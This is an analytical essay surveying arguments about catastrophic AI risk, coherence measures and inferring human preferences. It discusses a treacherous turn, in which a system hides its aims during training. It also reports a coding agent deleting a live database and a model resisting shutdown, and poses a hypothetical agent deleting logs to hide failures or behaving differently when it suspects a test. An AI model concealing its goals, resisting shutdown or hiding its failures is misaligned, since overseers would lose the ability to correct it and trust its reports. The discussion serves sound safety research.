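The objection is much weaker if a system has a good chance of near-total control, because almost any agent would value being able to bring about almost any outcome. Whether an agent would try for that control depends on what it already has. If total control is worth 1 and a failed attempt is worth 0, an agent whose current prospects are worth 0.9 will try only if its chance of success is above 90%, while one whose prospects are worth 0.2 will try at anything above 20%. A preference ordering doesn't determine these thresholds, so this argument needs a utility function for the system.

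The theorems don't establish that catastrophe will follow, for two further reasons. First, developers don't choose a system's goals at random, and they may succeed in training it not to seek power. Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real systems will resemble random ones. Second, a machine can have power without people losing any. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would each accept any toppings another suggested, so each has complete power over the pizza. People lose power to an AI only if its goals differ from theirs and it doesn't defer to them.

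### Hiding an aim during training

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, describe a "treacherous turn", in which a system appears aligned during training and shows different priorities once it is deployed with enough capability. For this to be a deliberate strategy, the system must:

- have an aim that its developers would reject
- care about results beyond the current test
- understand that acting on the aim now would lead its developers to change it
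- be able to behave well in the meantime.

The motive is to protect its current goal, which is another convergent instrumental goal. An agent that wants paperclips can expect fewer of them if someone changes what it wants. Suppose it would gain 1 unit by acting on its goal during training, before the developers stepped in, and 100 units by waiting until release, if its goal survived. Waiting is the better choice if the chance of reaching release with its goal intact is above 1%. A system that cared only about the current test would take the 1 unit.

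A system can pass every test and fail later without hiding anything. The medical AI, for example, might choose the wrong treatment for its new patients, but it would do so whether or not anyone was watching. A habit of behaving well in anything that resembles a test would look more like concealment, but it would break down when the tests changed. A system with a goal to protect could instead find new ways to look safe. The argument therefore depends on a system having goals that extend further into the future than a task such as "answer this question".

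### Accidents and misuse

Other routes to disaster don't require a system with its own goals. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat misaligned AI as one of several pathways, alongside harmful use, organizational failure and competitive pressure to deploy. They also think that whether a system would seek power depends on its objectives and constraints, so capability alone doesn't determine it.

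In cases of misuse, a person supplies the goal. The AI may work as its designers intended when it helps someone build a weapon. If the model follows every instruction, a system-goal measure gives it the same score whether the user wants to bake bread or make a bomb, because the goal "follow the user's instructions" explains its behaviour equally well in both cases. A human-preference measure gives the two cases different scores, provided that it counts the preferences of the bomb's victims as well as those of the user, who got what they wanted.

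An accident requires even less. A system only has to control something important and make a mistake that nobody corrects before people are harmed. A machine that chose its outputs at random could meet these conditions. An accident becomes a catastrophe only if the damage also spreads and attempts to contain it fail. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest that this could happen, for example, if many institutions rely on the same models, because those institutions may all fail together. They insist that each such step needs its own evidence, and that people might be able to recover even from a civilization-scale disaster.

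### Losing influence without a machine that wants it

In January 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a risk they called gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence through institutions and markets that no single system steers. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) summarize reasoning of this kind in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Economies, states and cultures have so far needed human labour, thought and consent, so workers can exert influence by striking, customers by shopping elsewhere, and voters by removing a government. If AI can replace what these people contribute, withholding it gives them less influence.

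The argument assumes that people's influence depends on others needing them, that organizations will replace people with AI, and that nothing else will protect people's influence. Competition makes the second assumption more plausible, since an organization that refuses to automate may lose to one that automates. The argument doesn't require the AI systems to have goals of their own, although the companies involved do. Grey and Segerie note that risks of this type don't require any single AI system to behave badly.

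Handing over decisions does not by itself disempower people permanently. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people may keep the right to take decisions back, and the institutions and practical alternatives they would need to do so. The danger is that they lose these too, perhaps while living in comfort. Heitzig and Potham's power score would show this loss even if expected utility rose.

Even a good human-preference measure could miss the loss if someone applied it to one system at a time. Suppose 1,000 companies automate one after another, and workers can win concessions by striking as long as at least 500 companies still depend on them. Only the 501st company's switch ends the workers' bargaining power, so nearly all the systems look harmless when scored separately. To detect the loss, the measure has to compare a world in which all the companies automate with one in which none do.

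### Getting by with target sets

Some writers have tried to keep the argument about powerful, misdirected AI while assuming less about what goes on inside the AI. Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, rebuilt the argument from Flint's idea of a system that keeps moving towards a target set despite disturbances.

Shah defines tasks, performance and generality without referring to what an AI wants. A task is an environment together with a target set, such as a workshop and all the arrangements of its wood that count as a chair. An AI solves the task if adding it to the environment produces an optimizing system for that target set. It performs better if it reaches the target set faster and withstands more disturbances, and it is more general if it can solve more tasks of more kinds.

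The argument is that as AIs become more general, people will use them for more valuable tasks, and the AIs will also withstand more disturbances, possibly including attempts to switch them off. People may then end up with an AI that reliably reaches a target they didn't quite intend. The result will tend to be bad, because it is easy to get human values slightly wrong in ways that are disastrous.

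This reconstruction removes motives but keeps a kind of goal, because a target set is a ranking with only two levels, inside and outside. A measure of how reliably a system reaches the set is therefore still a system-goal measure, though one based entirely on behaviour. Shah also has to limit the argument to tasks that someone judges "interesting", because almost any object solves the task of leaving the air molecules wherever they end up.

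The weakest step is the claim that the AI would resist being switched off. A delivery robot that finds its way around every locked door may do nothing when someone removes its battery. To expect resistance, we need either evidence that systems robust to one kind of disturbance are also robust to others, or a reason why being switched off would matter to the system. The power-seeking argument provides such a reason, but it depends on the system having a goal that being switched off would frustrate.

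Many researchers hope to build an AI that *tries* to do what people want, even if it sometimes fails. Shah noted that this hope is hard to state in terms of target sets alone, because they leave out motives. The definition also makes it hard to separate ability from willingness. In Shah's example, a person may be capable of locking puppies in cages and still never do it.

### Capability and an opinion

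In February 2026, people argued over whether more capable AI systems act more coherently. One commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, an essay criticizing a study of how models fail, thought the case for AI risk didn't need coherence. The commenter reasoned that agents normally have opinions about how things should be, but that an ant colony's opinions won't matter for long if someone more capable lives next to it. Humanity would be in the colony's position with advanced AI, on this view.

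The commenter observed that Google is much more capable than it was with fewer than ten employees, although its parts probably work together less well. Another participant added that a disorganized agent can permanently disempower a better organized one if it is sufficiently more intelligent. An AI could therefore be dangerous even if no single utility function explained its behaviour. It might score low on MEG for every goal an observer tried, as might a person with many unrelated projects.

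Opinions about how things should be are goals, even if there are many of them and they change. A commenter wrote that one could make the case for AI risk by "just talking of capabilities (and maybe values)", but the argument fails without the values. A program that forecasts the weather far better than any human is very capable, but it has no goals that it would pursue at our expense.

The argument also works only if the more capable party wants things that conflict with what the weaker one wants. An entomologist who lives next to an anthill, for example, may put a fence around it to protect it. Whether an AI would treat people the same way is the old question of whether its developers can give it the right values. So this version of the argument doesn't require the system to have one consistent goal, but it still depends on the system wanting something and not caring enough about what we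 want.

The table shows what each argument requires:

| Argument | Does the system need goals? | Why people would call the result bad | Measure required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy failure | Yes, at least a target to optimize | The proxy omits something they value | Both |
| Power-seeking | Yes, but almost any goals will do | They lose control, or the system uses its power against their wishes | Both |
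| Hidden aims | Yes, and they must be long-term | They would have rejected the aim | Both |
| Shah's target sets | Only a target that it reaches despite interference | It is the wrong target | Both |
| The anthill | Yes, but they may be numerous and changeable | Their own wishes stop counting | Both |
| Accidents | No | The mistake harms them | Human-preference |
| Misuse | No, the user supplies them | The user harms others | Human-preference |
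| Gradual disempowerment | No | They lose influence they want to keep | Human-preference, for many systems together |

### How experts divide

Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, the experts saw the group's answers and comments and could revise their own. They rated severity only for risks they claimed to know about, and 125 claimed expertise in "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values".

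For each risk, the experts estimated the probability of a catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or harm on a similar scale to things such as democracy or privacy. They did this once on the assumption that nobody would take extra precautions and once on the assumption of practical, cost-effective ones. Their average answers for five of the risks were:

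| Risk | No extra precautions | Practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 22% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Centralization of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 17% | 7% |

The panel took the risk from AI with its own goals seriously, but gave similar or higher figures to risks that don't depend on such goals. Weapons and cyberattacks are misuse, and power can become centralized in people's hands. The top category, dangerous capabilities, mixes the two kinds of argument because it covers malicious users, misaligned systems and malfunctions. The gaps between the figures are small compared with the uncertainty, since the range for weapons and cyberattacks alone is 15% to 28%. Saeri and colleagues also warn that experts who volunteer for surveys about AI risk may be more worried than other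 experts.

In written comments on AI pursuing its own goals, experts disagreed about whether it would do so. One didn't think AI tools were advanced enough to create their own goals. Another thought any harm would come from human values "imprinted into the model". On the other side, one expert expected that by 2030 models would complete engineering tasks that take a person one or two weeks, and that a misaligned model might carry out a sustained cyberattack on infrastructure. Another expected many narrow systems with separate targets, such as profit or user engagement, and therefore more harms that were each smaller.

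One participant answered the doubters by citing a coding agent that deleted part of a company's live database. The agent was working through a checklist it had written to complete a job for a person. The participant counted the subtask as a goal of the AI's that conflicted with the person's. Someone else could call the same event an accident. The survey's definition doesn't settle which description is right, because it covers any AI system that acts in conflict with human goals or values, including systems whose designers introduced the problem by mistake. An expert could deny that machines have goals of their own and still give this category a high probability. The 17% therefore doesn't measure how likely the experts thought AI systems were to have such goals.

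People who disagree about AI risk often agree about which outcomes would be bad. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the arguments that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast. It found that optimists and pessimists about existential risk differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about causes. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun expects countermeasures to keep pace with the dangers, while Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine.

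Values and definitions played a larger part in the debate about AI companions. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a company that makes them, points to measured reductions in loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doesn't dispute those measurements, but he questions whether relief from an artificial partner is the good that people were looking for. Anyone who scores a companion by human preferences has to answer that question first, whereas extinction is bad on almost any account of what people want.

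## Whether AI errors look like the pursuit of a wrong goal

Several arguments for AI risk assume that a capable system will pursue some goal consistently. Researchers can look for signs of this in the mistakes models already make. A model that reliably pursues a wrong goal should make the same kind of mistake each time, while the mistakes of a merely unreliable model should vary.

In a 2023 blog post, the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the "hot mess theory", which holds that smarter agents behave less coherently. His evidence was a survey of 14 scientists. Some listed 60 AI models, organisms, people and organizations. One group then ranked these by intelligence, and another ranked them by how well a single consistent goal could explain their behaviour. Within each category, the smarter entities tended to rank as less coherent.

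Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot, and the scientists who took part disagreed widely about coherence. A crow may seem less coherent than a sea anemone only because people understand fewer of its actions. Even if the theory is right that smarter agents are less coherent, an agent can still achieve 50% more if its abilities triple while the share of them it applies coherently halves.

### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

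Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with measurements. They gave models the same question many times and split the average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how far individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error, so it is 0 for a model that always gives the same wrong answer.

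Suppose a question has four options and A is correct. Write each answer as four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, and add up the squared differences from the correct answer. A right answer then has an error of 0, and a wrong one has an error of 2. Four models might score as follows (an original calculation):

| Model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
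|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0% |
| B, C and D equally often | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 | 33% |
| All four equally often | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 50% |
| A 90% of the time, B 10% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.2 | 90% |

The model in the last row makes the same mistake every time it goes wrong, yet it has the highest error-incoherence. When a model switches between the right answer and one wrong answer, its error-incoherence equals the share of right answers. A model that pursued the same wrong goal in one run out of ten could therefore look very incoherent.

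Hägele and colleagues mostly used a version of the formula based on logarithms, but they found similar trends with the version in the table.

Bias exists only relative to a target people have chosen. If B were the correct answer, the last model's variance would still be 0.18, but its bias² would be 1.62 and its error-incoherence would be 10% instead of 90%. MEG can test any goal an observer suggests, but this method compares a model only with the goal people intended. This human-preference measure gives only indirect evidence about the system's own goals, because a model that always misses the intended target may not be aiming at another one. For example, a student who has memorized the wrong formula gives the same wrong answer every time without pursuing a different goal.

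### What the models did

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. They did the research in the summer of 2025, and stronger models have since replaced all of these. They collected at least 30 samples per question or task, using four kinds of test:

- **Knowledge:** multiple-choice questions on advanced science and general subjects. The worked examples in the prompt also varied between samples.
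- **Coding:** 500 problems from real software projects, scored by which automated tests the model's code passed.
- **Safety:** questions about matters such as being disconnected, each with an answer that the researchers counted as safe.
- **Imitating an optimizer:** a mathematical task for small networks that the researchers trained themselves.

The clearest result was that variance made up a larger share of the error on all four kinds of test when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. For example, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt at one question about being disconnected.

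Harder questions usually take more reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also split attempts at the same question into those with more reasoning than usual and those with less. The two groups were about equally accurate, but the longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence. They found the same pattern in coding when they split attempts by the number of actions.

The results for model size were mixed. On easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions they were less consistent, although this trend was noisy. Two other model families, Gemma 3 and Llama 3, also became more accurate with size, but only Gemma 3's errors became less consistent on the hardest general-knowledge questions.

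Averaging 32 answers from o4-mini cut the variance to about one thirty-second of that of a single answer and left the bias unchanged. For the model in the table that picks all four options equally often, averaging 32 answers would cut error-incoherence from 50% to 3%, but the averaged answer would still be a guess, giving each option a 25% chance. Averaging is also rarely possible for actions, since an agent that has deleted a database can't go back and try again.

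In the optimizer task, networks learned to copy a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As the networks grew from about 47,000 parameters to 5 million, their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

Variance means something different in this task, though, because the networks always gave the same output for the same input. The variation came from 4,096 different starting points. A network that always stopped one unit short of the target would end up one unit to the left if it started on the left, and one unit to the right if it started on the right. Its average position would be on target, so its error-incoherence would be 100%, even though its mistake is regular.

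### When the training objective is wrong

A model can also miss people's target because its developers trained it to hit another one. Hägele and colleagues therefore divide bias into two parts:

bias = (model's average result − training objective) + (training objective − intended objective)

Suppose people want a room at 20°, but training rewards a model for keeping it at 23°. The room is at 22° half the time and 26° the other half, so it averages 24°. The bias is 4°, of which 1° comes from the model and 3° from the objective. The total error is the squared bias plus the variance, 4² + 2² = 20, so variance accounts for 20% of it.

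Better training could remove the model's 1° of bias and the fluctuations. The room would then stay at exactly 23°, with a total error of 9 and an error-incoherence of 0. Hägele and colleagues worry about this outcome. They think their own tasks had no serious problem of this kind, but expect badly chosen objectives to cause most of the remaining error as models improve. Their results therefore do little to weaken the argument about proxies. Hägele and colleagues recommend more research on choosing objectives, and they consider it less likely that a model will consistently pursue a goal nobody trained it to pursue.

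### Criticism and revision

The study drew objections on LessWrong, an online forum where many people discuss AI safety. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* pointed out that a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of one in a million would score as almost entirely incoherent, although it hardly ever went wrong, and questioned why anyone should find that reassuring. Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the study, replied that it would be a much better position to be in, because any unintended goal would probably change between runs and over time. That would make it harder for many copies of a model to work towards the same harmful end. But a single run can do lasting damage, and error-incoherence doesn't measure how much.

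At the other extreme, a broken model that always gives the same answer is perfectly coherent by this measure. The essay added that a rock is too. Sohl-Dickstein agreed about the broken model but said that a rock has no score until someone specifies an objective for it. A commenter also defended the study, saying that it concerns very capable systems, so how it scores rocks matters little. This is reasonable, but the broken model still shows that consistent error is not enough to prove that a system has a goal.

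The essay raised the same objection about the optimizer task. The smaller networks had more bias because they couldn't follow the path to the lowest point, and nothing suggests that they were aiming elsewhere. Sohl-Dickstein found the objection confusing, since a lack of ability can itself make a system tend to behave in a certain way. But the two causes lead to different predictions, because more ability would help a struggling network reach the lowest point, while it would make a system with a wrong goal better at achieving that goal.

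Another commenter thought the result about length was trivial, because models make more mistakes on complex tasks. But more mistakes don't automatically raise error-incoherence. If the last model in the table chose A only 60% of the time and B the rest, its error-incoherence would fall from 90% to 60%. Comparing attempts at the same question also answers part of this objection.

But the nature of the questions could explain the pattern. For some questions, a short argument may plausibly support only one answer while longer arguments can lead to several, so long attempts would vary more whichever model produced them. A better test is to change the amount of reasoning deliberately. When Hägele and colleagues gave models larger reasoning budgets, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. So long reasoning may be a sign that a model is struggling rather than the cause of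 its inconsistency.

Varied behaviour can also be skilful. As one commenter noted, the best strategy in some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, is to act unpredictably. This matters for systems that have opponents, but little for questions with one right answer.

The critics and the authors also disagreed about systems that hide their aims. Sohl-Dickstein argued that such a system would show up as bias because it would consistently achieve an outcome people didn't want. In the critics' discussion, the essay's author replied that the system could look incoherent but friendly while people were measuring it. The reply is right about a system that waits and behaves well throughout testing, because its only errors there will be unintended and may vary from run to run.

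The authors accepted some of the criticism. One of them wrote that "coherence" had caused confusion, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The study did not examine how few errors models make, or whether the errors within a single run are related. Later versions of the paper and blog post use "error incoherence". Sohl-Dickstein apologized for parts of the original blog post, which the team had written hastily.

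The original post called the results "evidence" that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of goals nobody trained for. Hägele and colleagues now call the results "a piece of evidence". They have also narrowed their claim that variance dominates on complex tasks. The claim is now about long tasks, and their data support this version better.

### More capable systems

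Sohl-Dickstein defends extrapolating from these experiments by pointing out that trends in small AI systems have often continued in much larger ones. But here the trend with size changed direction depending on how hard the questions were. The trend with length was more robust, but it comes from comparing long and short attempts by the same model, so we can't infer from it how a better model would behave on a task of a given length. A task that was long and hard for Sonnet 4 may be easy for its successors, and on easy questions the larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors.

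Other research suggests that inconsistency can persist as models improve. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released over 24 months and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. One of its measures of consistency is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. A model that succeeds half the time scores 0, while one that succeeds 90% or 10% of the time scores 0.64. A low score means that users can't count on getting the same result twice, but it can't be used to tell what the model was aiming at.

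The evidence counts against a single strong, unintended goal having caused most of the failures in these tests, but it is less informative about weak or occasional tendencies. For instance, GPT-OSS-20B picked up a useless key in 17% of runs in the grid experiment described earlier. If picking up the key counted as the error, and the rate were the same in every grid, error-incoherence would be 83%, even though the model had a recognizable tendency to pick up keys. The anthill argument also doesn't require a single consistent goal.

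Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, warns that a model's outputs can drift away from reality while it still passes standard tests. This drift would be a form of bias, but researchers can detect bias only if their answer key is correct and covers the situations where the model is used. Kinne therefore thinks the study is a poor basis for advising organizations to focus on accidents instead of misaligned goals.

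### Separating a wrong goal from repeated incompetence

A coding agent that deletes files without permission may have an objective that conflicts with its user's, or it may have misunderstood or forgotten its instructions. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of reported incidents, describes the boundary between the two as inherently blurred. It predicts that incompetence will become a less plausible explanation for some incidents as models become more capable.

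*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) says a system has learned a wrong goal only if it can achieve the intended goal in the new situation but its behaviour fits a different one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a video game agent that had learned to collect a coin at the end of each level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent kept running to the end. It still got past the obstacles, so a general lack of skill doesn't explain why it ignored the coin.

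*The Hot Mess Paper Conflates Three Distinct Failure Modes* suggests testing language models by changing what they know. Researchers could repeat important information just before the model acts, in case it has lost track of it, and give the model a way to ask for more. The essay attributes any remaining failures to the model's values. In one test of this kind, Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped resisting shutdown once the prompt made clear that allowing shutdown took priority.

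Failures that survive both changes might still come from a bad habit, so a full experiment needs to change the situation as well. Suppose a coding agent deletes its error log in 30 of 100 runs, although its instructions say to keep it. Researchers suspect that it wants to hide its failures. They first give it the single task of tidying a folder without deleting the log. If it can't do this reliably, they have no good evidence of a wrong goal. If it can, they return to the original task and make three changes, one at a time:

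| Change | If it wants to hide failures | If it habitually deletes logs | If it forgets the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the instruction just before the agent tidies up | It still tries to hide them | It may still delete the log | It keeps the log |
| Make sure the log contains no failures | It has no reason to delete the log | It deletes the log as often as before | It deletes the log as often as before |
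| Block the usual delete command | It looks for another way to hide them | It tries the command and moves on | It tries the command and moves on |

The researchers should write down these predictions before they start, because after seeing the results they could always find a goal that fits them. They also need many runs of each version, since the agent deletes the log only 30% of the time and may do so for more than one reason. Measuring error-incoherence wouldn't distinguish between the three explanations, because all three are consistent with the same 30% rate in the original task. The second and third changes are the most informative, since they test whether the agent's behaviour depends on what it would gain from deleting the log.

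The experiment works only if the agent doesn't change its behaviour when it suspects it is being tested. An agent that wanted to hide its failures might take the repeated instruction as a sign that someone was watching, and keep the log. The researchers would then wrongly conclude that it had forgotten the instruction.

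## Whether human preferences remove the dependence on an observer

Finding out what a system is aiming at takes careful experiments, which the system can spoil if it notices it is being tested. Scoring its effects by what people want avoids this problem. It also seems to answer the objection that any result comes first in some ranking. If an observer invents a ranking that puts a particular sequence of 30 coin flips first, that sequence scores 30 bits. But people don't care which sequence comes up, so all sequences tie in their ranking. The chance of doing at least as well as the actual result is then 1, and the score is −log₂ 1, or 0 bits.

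Someone can say that a rock optimizes for being a rock. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call something an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals, which they think is rarely true of rocks. A human-preference measure doesn't require anyone to decide whether a rock is an agent. It gives the rock zero for staying put, which harms nobody, and a bad score for rolling into a house.

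A measure based on human preferences still depends on people, since it would give different results if they wanted different things. But the choice of ranking is no longer arbitrary, because a sceptic who picks a ranking on which a deadly machine did well is not measuring harm to people.

That is a strong argument, but an evaluator still has to turn people's wishes into a ranking. This means finding out what those wishes are, deciding which to use when they conflict or change, and choosing a baseline and a list of outcomes.

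### Preferences that fit the same behaviour

One way to learn what people want is to watch what they do. Because people make mistakes, an observer has to infer both what they want and how well they pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't separate the two.

A "planner" here is whatever turns a person's preferences into behaviour. A reward function R gives a number for each action in each situation, and π is what the person does in every possible situation. A planner p and a reward function R fit the person if p(R) = π.

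Suppose Maria takes an umbrella when it rains and leaves it at home when it is dry. Most people would say that she wants to stay dry without carrying things needlessly, and that she chooses sensibly. But three other explanations fit her behaviour just as well:

| What Maria wants | How she chooses | Effect of an AI that hides her umbrella when it rains |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | She follows a fixed routine, whatever she wants | Neutral |
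| To carry an umbrella in the rain and at no other time, for its own sake | She does what she wants most | Harmful |
| To carry an umbrella when it is dry and never in the rain | She does what she wants least | Beneficial |

The last explanation works because two reversals cancel out. If −p is the planner that does with any preferences what p would do with the opposite ones, then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. Reversing the sensible explanation in the same way gives one in which Maria wants to get wet but consistently acts against that preference. A human-preference measure can therefore give the same AI a good score or a bad one, depending on which explanation the evaluator adopts.

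Watching Maria for longer would not help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every situation. When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program, as Kosoy's measure of goal-directed intelligence does. Suppose the shortest program for Maria's behaviour takes a million bits. No pair that fits her can be much shorter, because running the planner on the preferences reproduces her behaviour. Each of the three pairs in the table takes that program plus a few instructions, so all three are close to the minimum length.

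They also argue that the sensible explanation is longer, because it has to specify all of a person's biases. In one experiment, how much people would pay for goods changed when they thought about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what people want has to include how much of each price was a mistake. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and the sensible explanation might be the shortest if it describes how the brain works. But its reverse would be only a few bits longer, so simplicity would still be a poor reason to trust it.

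Kosoy's measure would exclude all three rows of the table. It selects a goal that is much simpler than the behaviour needed to achieve it, and staying dry fits that description better than anything in the table. But the measure assumes that Maria is good at getting what she wants, which behaviour can't confirm. It would also give the wrong answer for someone who is very skilful at feeding an addiction they want to be rid of.

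### Preferences as a stance

In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, a 2019 essay, Armstrong concludes that a person's preferences are an interpretation somebody chooses for a purpose, not a fact about the person. Dennett's intentional stance is used to predict behaviour, and its predictions can turn out wrong. Armstrong's "preference stance" is used to work out what people want in order to help them get it, and all the explanations of Maria's behaviour predict it equally well. On this view, people find one interpretation natural because evolution gave them similar ways of understanding each other. A superintelligent AI without this shared instinct could predict humans perfectly and still conclude that they were fully rational, and Armstrong says it wouldn't be wrong.

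A reader called Veedrac objected that people obviously have preferences, and compared them to temperature. A thermometer's numbers could go up or down as things get hotter, and neither scale is simpler, but some things really are hotter than others. Similarly, Veedrac argued, there can be many ways to write a person's preferences as a function, even though the person really does like some things more than others. Armstrong replied that people have preferences in a subjective sense, which they can define through empathy and reflection, and that this is enough.

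The comparison with temperature helps because we can test independently which of two objects is hotter, since heat flows from the hotter one to the colder one. Veedrac's equivalent for preferences is a person's feelings. If that is right, Maria's discomfort in the rain determines which explanation is true, but an observer still needs to know that discomfort is bad. The disagreement therefore matters less for measurement than it first appears, because on either view the evaluator must supply something that isn't in the record of behaviour.

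Looking inside a person's head may not be enough for the evaluator to identify their preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand and stays in the game, although Bob is acting as if his hand is even stronger. She may want to win money and be judging Bob's hand from the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and be judging his hand from his confidence. If Alice were a program, reading her code could reveal which calculation she used. But the evaluator would have to know that a variable labelled "chance of winning" really represented the chance of winning, and a brain doesn't have labelled variables.

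### Adding assumptions about people

Armstrong and Mindermann's result doesn't make the search for preferences hopeless, but they say the search requires "normative assumptions". These are assumptions about what people want or what counts as reasoning well, and observation can't supply them.

Economists have long made such assumptions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a study that inferred Danish drivers' preferences from the cars they owned and traded, assuming they chose what was best for them. The study found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on petrol would make most Danes better off while raising more money and cutting pollution. Researchers at Google likewise inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. The assumption of rationality is fairly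 safe for drivers choosing a route, but much less so for people deciding whether to gamble or smoke.

More realistic assumptions about how people make choices can help an observer infer their preferences. Suppose someone would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30. An observer who assumes that people discount the future at a constant rate can't explain both choices. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) allows for people who discount short delays more steeply, and determines how much ambiguity about their preferences remains. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calculates how far people can depart from an assumed way of reasoning before the observer infers the wrong preferences.

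*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) recommends another approach, which is to watch people do tasks where someone already knows what they want. It cites a study that estimated drivers' skill by assuming they didn't want to hit obstacles. For Maria, this approach would start by assuming that she doesn't like getting wet, which rules out the reversed explanation.

Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, describes two possibilities for how many such assumptions an AI needs. In the optimistic one, a few labelled examples of preferences and biases are enough for an AI to make sense of everything people have written about the subject and learn the rest from it. In the pessimistic one, preferences and biases are too entangled in the brain for a few examples to separate them, and greater intelligence doesn't help because the categories are unclear. Language models can now discuss people's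 motives much as people do. This favours the optimistic case in familiar situations, but it is weaker evidence about situations where people disagree over what counts as a mistake.

A commenter on that essay suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. If a smoker wishes they didn't smoke, an observer has two conflicting pieces of evidence, which suggests a bias. But to conclude that the smoking is the mistake rather than the disapproval, the observer must trust what people say over what they do.

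### People who want different things

Even if an evaluator knew exactly what everyone wanted, people would still disagree. Korinek and Balwit distinguish "direct alignment" with whoever operates a system from "social alignment" with everyone it affects. In one of their examples, a developer builds a recommender to keep people on a social network and leaves it running after finding that it is polarizing them. The system has succeeded by the developer's preferences but failed by society's.

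A measure that covers everyone has to combine their preferences. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet showed that voting won't always do it. Suppose three people rank three options:

| Person | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Cara | C | A | B |

A majority of a group can prefer A to B, while majorities also prefer B to C and C to A. Majority voting then gives the group no consistent ranking, even though each member has one. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of combining individual rankings can always produce a consistent group ranking and also meet a few other reasonable-looking conditions, unless one person decides everything.

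Eckersley notes in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that Arrow's theorem may not apply to AI systems, partly because the theorem rules out comparing how strongly different people feel. With utility functions, an evaluator could add up everyone's gains and losses. But the unit of a utility function is arbitrary, so somebody has to decide how one person's units compare with another's. If an AI makes Ann better off by 3 and Ben worse off by 2, the total is +1. If the evaluator measures Ben's utility in units half the size, his loss becomes 4 and the total is −1.

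Eckersley is more worried about decisions that affect who will exist. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved that several plausible principles about such decisions can't all be true. Here is one of those proofs with illustrative numbers, where a life at level 100 is wonderful and a life at level 3 is barely worth living:

1. Start with a million people at level 100. Raise them all to 101 and add a huge number of people at level 1. This is no worse, since everyone already there gains and the new lives are worth living.
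2. Now share welfare equally, with everyone at level 2. This is at least as good if enough people were added, because equality can make up for the million people's loss.
3. Raise everyone to level 3. This is better, because everyone gains.
4. But the original million wonderful lives are at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living, so the last population can't be better than the first.

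Any complete ranking of these populations must break at least one of the four principles. Eckersley therefore suggests that an AI's objective should leave some outcomes unranked or give probabilities for which is better. Probabilities can spread the violations across the principles but can't eliminate them. Every ranking breaks at least one principle, so the four principles' chances of being broken add up to at least 100%, and at least one principle has a chance of 25% or more.

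### Small differences under strong optimization

Disagreements that are harmless in daily life may become serious if a very powerful system acts on one person's values. *Value fragility and AI takeover* (Carlsmith, 2024) defines value fragility as the claim that slightly different values lead to importantly different outcomes under extreme optimization. Some writers use this claim to argue that an AI with almost the right values would still ruin the future.

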